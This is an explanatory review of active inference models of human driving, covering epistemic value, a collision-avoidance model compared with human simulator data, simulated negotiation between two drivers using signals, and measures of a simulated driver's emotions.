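These patterns are encouraging because Engström and colleagues did not program them in separately. However, the patterns agree with human data only in direction, as they did not test whether the effects are the same size as in people. The summary statistics come from ten 30-second runs per condition. Some of the comparisons are also loose. The "steering reversals" count every time step on which the front wheels turned more than 0.14 degrees, even if the steering did not change direction. One of the human studies cited for glance length compared curves with straight roads, whereas the simulation changed the width of a straight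 road.

The simulated glances are unrealistic. A look at the road typically lasts only one 200-millisecond step, because the simulated driver takes in everything at once. The gaze preference of −7 isn't based on measurements of how much people want to text, so the model can't yet predict how long a particular driver will look away.

The model's preferences apply to observations, so a driver who looks away isn't penalized for being off-center. To keep the driver from ignoring the lane, Engström and colleagues assume that it always notices when it crosses a lane boundary, as if it had driven over a rumble strip. They call this "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest defining preferences over states instead.

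### Does a driver need a separate reason to seek information?

A reward-maximizing planner will also give up some reward for information it can act on, even if the reward has no term for information. Suppose that driving past the bus at full speed scores 0 if nobody is there and −100 if a pedestrian is. Slowing down scores −10 either way, and looking first reveals whether someone is there but subtracts 1 from the score. With a 20 percent chance of a pedestrian, full speed has an expected score of −20, so a driver who can't look should slow down and accept −10. A driver who looks first can go at full speed four times out of five and slow down otherwise, which raises the expected score to 0.2 × −10 − 1 = −3.

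A planner restricted to fixed sequences can't make later actions depend on what the driver sees. Its options include "look, then slow down", which scores −11, and "look, then drive at full speed", which scores −21. Both score worse than slowing down without looking, so it never looks. The 2024 driver model plans in this way, so it needs epistemic value as a separate reason to look. It also needs epistemic value in the phone example, because a fixed plan can't adjust the steering to what the driver sees after looking up.

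The added term is only a rough substitute for planning ahead. In the example, a bonus of 0.50 raises the score for looking and then slowing down to −10.5, which is still below −10. Yet looking is worth 8 before subtracting the penalty for it. The bonus would be the same if the driver were about to stop at a red light anyway and had no use for the information.

Wei compared two planners with the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the most expected reward given the driver's beliefs. Both plan as if later observations could not change their beliefs, but one adds epistemic value to its reward. Wei proved an upper limit on how much reward each planner loses relative to the Bayes-optimal policy, and the limit is lower for the planner that adds epistemic value. Expected free energy, which includes epistemic value, therefore approximates the Bayes-optimal policy by compensating for information the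 planner would otherwise ignore.

This explains well what the term does, but the theorem doesn't cover the hidden pedestrian because it assumes an information gain of at least 2 nats at every step, and a clear view behind the bus provides only 0.50 nats. Wei describes the assumption as conservative. A lower limit on the worst case also doesn't guarantee better performance in any particular case.

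Planners can avoid the problem by considering how each future observation would change their beliefs and later choices, which active inference researchers call sophisticated inference. According to *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), standard active inference maximizes reward only when it plans a single step ahead, even if its preferences are so sharp that reward dominates the score. The sophisticated version does so over any finite number of steps, as long as its beliefs are exact. Wei points out that once a planner can react in this way, the epistemic term no longer compensates for a missing ability and may lead the planner away from its task.

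Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, tested the information-gain term in planners that do react to later observations. Their simulated agents ran noisy tests, each of which reduced their reward, before committing to an answer. In a task with four possible conditions and two tests, adding information gain raised the success rate from 89.2 to 97.1 percent and also increased the reward. It made almost no difference when agents had only one way of observing. With 100 times the weight on information gain in the four-condition task, agents ran about 13 tests per episode and earned less reward than they did without it.

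The planners searched only a few steps ahead, and the bonus increased their reward by helping them choose tests whose benefits came later than that. A planner that searched all the way to the end would by definition maximize expected reward, so no bonus could increase it. The gains therefore don't show that reward maximization is the wrong goal.

Cooper and Velasquez also advise against the epistemic term in navigation tasks where moving already provides useful observations. The hidden pedestrian scenario is close to that case, since driving forward eventually reveals whether anyone is there. In the phone scenario, the only way to observe is to look at the road. In both scenarios, a planner that reacts to later observations might therefore do about as well without the term. Engström and colleagues did not include such a planner for comparison.

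The weight on information gain has a definite meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. If every reward were ten times larger, information would count for a tenth as much. Cooper and Velasquez argue that active inference fixes this weight at 1, which would spare modelers from tuning it, but the influence of information still depends on the preferences. Wei points out that information counts for less when preferences are more precise. Engström and colleagues set the preferences by hand, so they also set how much the modeled driver values information.

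Researchers also disagree about whether the theory requires this objective. Millidge and colleagues concluded that the epistemic term in expected free energy is "present by construction" and does not follow from minimizing free energy in the future. They don't object to using the term, and they propose another objective that also contains it but starts from the divergence between predicted and desired futures.

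*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2026) examines four versions of the expected free energy formula and finds a known justification for only two. The sum of pragmatic and epistemic value used in the driver model isn't one of those two. Without a justification, the model can still describe drivers well, but its success wouldn't count as evidence for the free energy theory behind it.

Human data could help settle whether drivers value information for its own sake. A driver who is about to stop anyway gains nothing practical from a better view of what is behind a bus, so a pure reward maximizer wouldn't give up any comfort to get one. A driver with an explicit epistemic term would, if the loss of comfort were small enough. The 2024 simulations can't distinguish between the two, because the information in them always helps the driver go faster or text for longer.

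## Modeling collision avoidance and interaction with other road users

The driver that Engström and colleagues simulated in 2024 makes a new plan every 200 milliseconds, so it would react to an emergency faster than people do. To model collision avoidance, Schumann and colleagues kept that model's particles, cross-entropy search and expected free energy, but limited what the driver can see, predict and do in the time available. They also wrote the dynamics by hand, so the model doesn't need recordings of crashes, which AIDA's training data lacked.

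### Limits on seeing, predicting and planning

The simulated driver has to estimate another car's distance and speed from the car's visual angle, which is how wide the car looks, and from looming, the rate at which that angle grows. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, closing at speed *v*, the angle is about *w*/*d* and the looming is about *wv*/*d*². The driver can't detect looming below 0.00215 radians per second, a value from an earlier experiment. The simulated cars are 1.72 meters wide, so a driver 25 meters behind one can detect a closing speed of about 0.8 meters per second or more. At 50 meters, the minimum is about 3.1 meters per second. Distance estimates also get worse farther away, because doubling the distance quadruples the distance error caused by a given error in the angle.

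To predict what the other car will do, the driver moves its particles forward with random changes in acceleration and steering. Some of these particles will show an oncoming car swerving across the road, and a driver who took them all seriously would keep taking evasive action for no reason. Schumann and colleagues therefore multiply the physical probability of each predicted state by a norm weight, which is the smaller of two numbers:

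- how well the other car complies with traffic norms in that state
- the harmonic mean of its compliance one step later and 4 seconds later, which is low if either value is low

Suppose being in the correct lane scores 1 and being outside it scores 0.01. While an oncoming car is in its lane, a future in which it stays there has a weight of 1, and one in which it leaves within 4 seconds has a weight of about 0.02. Once the car has crossed the line, every future has a weight of 0.01, whether or not the car goes back. The norm then no longer affects the driver's predictions, so the driver considers everything the car could physically do.

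The driver normally keeps its current policy and adds one action to the end at each step. Meanwhile it accumulates surprise:

E(t) = E(t−1) + λ × ε(t)

Here ε is the difference between the best possible pragmatic value over the next 6 seconds and the value the driver now expects from its policy. When E reaches 1, the driver searches for a completely new policy. Psychologists have long used this kind of evidence accumulation to explain reaction times. In most earlier driver models, the evidence was a perceptual signal such as looming, and reaching the threshold triggered a fixed response such as braking. In this model, the search may lead to braking, steering or both.

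The search covers only 100 policies in each of ten rounds, because people can't consider many options under time pressure. The simulated driver also needs 0.2 seconds to move its foot between the pedals.

### A braking emergency

In one run, two cars travel 1.5 seconds apart at 15 meters per second. The lead car brakes hard at 0.8 seconds, but the simulated driver behind doesn't perceive this until 1.4 seconds. It then predicts a collision, and its surprise builds up to the threshold at 2.0 seconds. The driver chooses to brake and stay in its lane, because at this speed slowing down lowers the pragmatic value less than changing lanes would. It still has to switch pedals, so its car starts to slow at 2.2 seconds, 1.4 seconds after the lead car braked.

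In another run, the cars travel at 25 meters per second with a one-second gap. The driver perceives the braking after only 0.2 seconds, then brakes and steers around the lead car, re-planning twice more to correct its path. Schumann and colleagues attribute the faster detection to a smaller distance between the cars. However, the distance is 25 meters, slightly more than the 22.5 meters in the first run, so the faster detection must have another explanation, perhaps chance.

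### Comparisons with human drivers

Schumann and colleagues list 26 main parameters. They took 12 from earlier work, mostly the 2024 model, and tuned 13 by hand to match human behavior in two scenarios, one with a braking lead car and one with an oncoming car that enters the driver's lane. For most of the 13 they tried only three or four values. They then used the same settings in a third scenario, at an intersection.

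For the braking scenario, Engström and his colleagues simulated 28 combinations of speed and gap 32 times each and compared the results with published regression lines for human response times and braking strength. As in the human data, the simulated driver took longer to respond when the gap was longer and braked harder when a collision was closer. Its response time leveled off at about 1 second for gaps of 1.5 seconds or less. It collided only at the shortest gap, 0.5 seconds, which the human data don't cover. The regression lines show averages, so the comparison can't show whether the simulated responses vary as much as human ones.

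The simulated driver mostly braked at low speeds and swerved at high speeds. At 15 meters per second, it was more likely to brake without steering when the gap was longer. Schumann and colleagues know of no experiment that has tested this prediction in detail.

The data for the second scenario came from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds. Leif Johnson and Engström worked on both the experiment and the model, so the data were not fully independent of the modelers. An oncoming car entered the participant's lane in one of three ways. In the steep version, it cut across sharply and left room to escape toward the opposite lane. In the shallow version, it entered only part of the lane and left room on the shoulder side. In the medium version, it headed straight for the participant. Schumann and colleagues ran the model 64 times on each version and compared the results with those of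 21 or 22 people.

Most people escaped toward the opposite lane in the steep version and toward the shoulder in the shallow one, but most collided in the medium version. The simulated driver showed the same pattern, colliding in 82.3 percent of runs of the medium version. This figure probably comes from a different set of runs, since 53 collisions in 64 would be 82.8 percent. In one medium run, the simulated driver first steered slightly toward the shoulder, as if the other car would return to its own lane. It re-planned four times without finding a safe way out.

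When Schumann and colleagues let the driver consider ten times as many policies, the collision rate in the medium version fell to 51.6 percent. Limited planning therefore accounts for more than a third of those collisions. They attribute the rest mainly to the driver's uncertainty about the other car and expectation that it will follow the rules.

The simulated driver's median response times were close to the human ones, but its steering times did not follow the human pattern. People steered sooner in the shallow version than in the steep one, but in the shallow version the simulated driver typically steered at least half a second later than they did. Schumann and colleagues suggest that many participants in the steep version braked first and steered only at the end. That could explain why people steered late in the steep version, but not why the simulated driver steered late in the shallow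 one.

The intersection data came from a simulator study in Guelph, Canada. Participants had a green light when a car from the right turned into their lane on red. In one version, that car waited at the stop line and set off when the participant was about 4 seconds away. In the other, it approached at constant speed and never stopped. Participants responded differently after experiencing one such event, so Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first response, which gave them 26 responses per version. They ran the model 96 times per version.

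Like the participants, the simulated driver avoided most collisions with the stopped car and often hit the moving one. Its median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds, or one model time step, of the human ones. About a tenth of participants hit the moving car without visibly reacting, possibly because of distraction, which the model doesn't represent. The simulated response times also varied less than the human ones, probably because every run used the same parameters.

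This result is more convincing than the first two because nobody had tuned the parameters to it. However, Schumann and colleagues did adjust the model's norms, programming only those relevant to each scenario. At the intersection, the modeled driver expected the other car to yield. Without the norms, the modeled driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every collision, so the match with human behavior depended on a rule the researchers had chosen for this scenario.

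### Which parts of the model matter

Schumann and colleagues also removed parts of the model one at a time.

| Part removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Surprise accumulation | Much faster responses, frequent collisions in the shallow version, and none with the car that didn't stop at the intersection |
| Random variation in predictions | No collisions in the oncoming-car or intersection scenarios |
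| Norms | Fewer collisions in the medium version, more in the shallow one, and almost none at the intersection |
| Pedal constraints | Braking about 0.2 seconds sooner |
| Looming, or only its threshold | Braking too early behind a distant lead car, with little change elsewhere |
| Epistemic value | Almost no change, except in response times behind a braking car |

Several of the simpler versions of the model had fewer collisions than people do, so they are less accurate models of human driving, and they aren't necessarily better drivers. The version without random predictions avoided the oncoming car by swerving early and decisively, but the swerve could have caused a collision if that car had returned to its lane.

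Schumann and colleagues expected epistemic value to matter little, since a driver can do almost nothing to find out where the other car will go. It is also small compared with the penalties. A collision at a relative speed of 10 meters per second has a pragmatic value of −10,000 and driving on a lane boundary has −1,000, while the answer to a yes-or-no question is worth at most 0.69 nats. But they report that epistemic value affects the driver's behavior when visibility is limited. They acknowledge that without it, the model would resemble belief-space model predictive control, an engineering method that also plans from uncertain beliefs. The comparisons with human behavior therefore support the limits and preferences Schumann and colleagues gave the simulated driver, but don't show that the model needs expected free energy.

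Surprise accumulation doesn't follow directly from the theory either. Schumann and colleagues say active inference could in principle produce it implicitly, but they added it as a separate mechanism so they could tune response times to human data.

The results depend most on λ and the collision penalty, and small changes to that penalty made the fit much worse. Their effects are hard to separate because, when a predicted collision causes most of the surprise, doubling the penalty speeds up the response about as much as doubling λ. Reaction times alone therefore can't distinguish a driver who fears collisions more from one who responds more readily to surprise.

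For comparison, Schumann and colleagues tested ADAPT, a neural network that predicts traffic movements, in the oncoming-car scenario. It did not match human behavior well, probably in part because its training data contained few emergencies. They tested only this network, so the result is little evidence of how well a network trained on more emergencies could do.

According to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Waymo and TU Delft publish active inference model for human crash avoidance*, Waymo uses the model as a benchmark for how well its automated driver avoids collisions. The benchmark depends on the model's settings. With ten times as many policies, the reference driver would avoid many more collisions in the medium version, and an automated vehicle would have to do better to match it. The code and simulation data are public, so other researchers can check how much the settings affect the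 results.

### Two drivers who both want to go first

In the collision-avoidance scenarios, the other car follows a fixed path whatever the driver does. In their paper on space-sharing conflicts, Schumann and colleagues simulate both drivers. A space-sharing conflict is a situation in which two or more road users appear to want the same piece of road at the same time. In this model, drivers can reduce their uncertainty about who will go first in three ways:

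- **Movement.** A driver who brakes early shows that the other can go, even without meaning to communicate.
- **Norms.** Each driver expects the other to stop at a stop sign and to give way to whoever is closer to the intersection.
- **Signals.** A driver can ask whether the other intends to yield, and the other can signal that it does. The model doesn't specify whether this happens through eye contact, a wave or something else.

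The priority rule makes planning much slower. Whether the other car should yield depends on where the driver's own car is, so the program has to predict the other car's movements separately for each policy it considers.

Asking is an epistemic action, and the model calculates the value of an honest answer in the same way as the value of a clear view behind the bus. The value is highest when the driver thinks the other is equally likely to yield or not, and falls to 0.20 nats when the driver is 95 percent sure that the other will yield. The driver asks only if the value of an answer exceeds a small penalty for the effort. A driver who notices the question and expects to arrive second incurs a penalty for not answering. A driver who sees the other signal that it will yield considers it unlikely that the other will go first, and no longer has to obey the priority rule.

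The two cars approach a crossing at 10 meters per second. One starts 65 meters away and the other between 65 and 90 meters away. Schumann and colleagues ran the scenario 50 times at each of six starting distances for the second car.

| Available cues | When both cars start 65 meters away | When one car starts closer |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Deadlock in nearly half of runs | With a lead of at least 5 meters, the closer car always goes first |
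| Movement and norms | Deadlock in 20 percent | Some deadlocks even with a large lead, and the farther car sometimes goes first |
| Movement and signals | No deadlocks | No deadlocks, though the closer car sometimes yields when its lead is small |
| All three | No deadlocks | A few deadlocks |

In a deadlock, both cars stop and each driver thinks the other might accelerate at any moment. With real drivers, one would probably edge forward. Norms usually help, but they can fail when the drivers disagree about who was closer. In one run, each driver concluded that the other had priority, so neither moved. A driver with a large lead can also lose its turn if it brakes early for the stop sign and the other driver brakes late and hard and gets there first.

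Signals work so well partly because Schumann and colleagues modeled drivers who are honest and believe each other. To test false signals, the researchers programmed one car to signal that it would yield while continuing at constant speed. Collisions occurred mostly when the other driver started about 3.5 to 5.5 meters ahead. Drivers with a larger lead crossed in time, while those with a smaller lead stopped trusting the signal early enough to brake. Their trust faded because the signaling car would have had to brake harder and harder to yield, which became increasingly implausible.

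Schumann and colleagues did not compare any of this with human data, because detailed recordings of this scenario aren't readily available. They say the model accounts for the well-established finding that drivers rarely use explicit signals. That claim is doubtful, because they also acknowledge that a simulated driver may be just as likely to ask about the other driver's intention when it is far ahead as when the two cars are level. Only signals change its belief about whether the other driver means to yield, so it can ask even when the cars' positions already make the answer clear. The simulated drivers can also see each other's signals equally well at any distance. Schumann and colleagues describe the signaling part as a proof of concept.

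### Measuring a simulated driver's emotions

In *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, Schumann and colleagues use the same quantities to calculate two dimensions of emotion. Valence, or how good or bad the driver feels, is the pragmatic value the driver now expects minus the value it expected under its last five policies. Arousal is the driver's uncertainty about whether there will be a collision. They adapted both measures from a simpler model of an agent searching for a lost object.

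Schumann and colleagues ran 128 simulations in each of two scenarios, one where an oncoming car may enter the driver's lane and one where another car may fail to yield at an intersection. In half of the runs, the other driver broke the rules. In those runs, the simulated driver's valence fell and its arousal rose. They label this combination anger, which people also report when others break traffic rules. But fear is also unpleasant and arousing, so these two measures can't distinguish anger from fear.

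In the runs that ended in a collision, arousal fell just before impact because the measure includes only uncertainty about whether a collision will happen, and by then the simulated driver was certain that it would. Schumann and colleagues recognize that a real driver would probably still be highly aroused, not knowing how bad the injuries would be.
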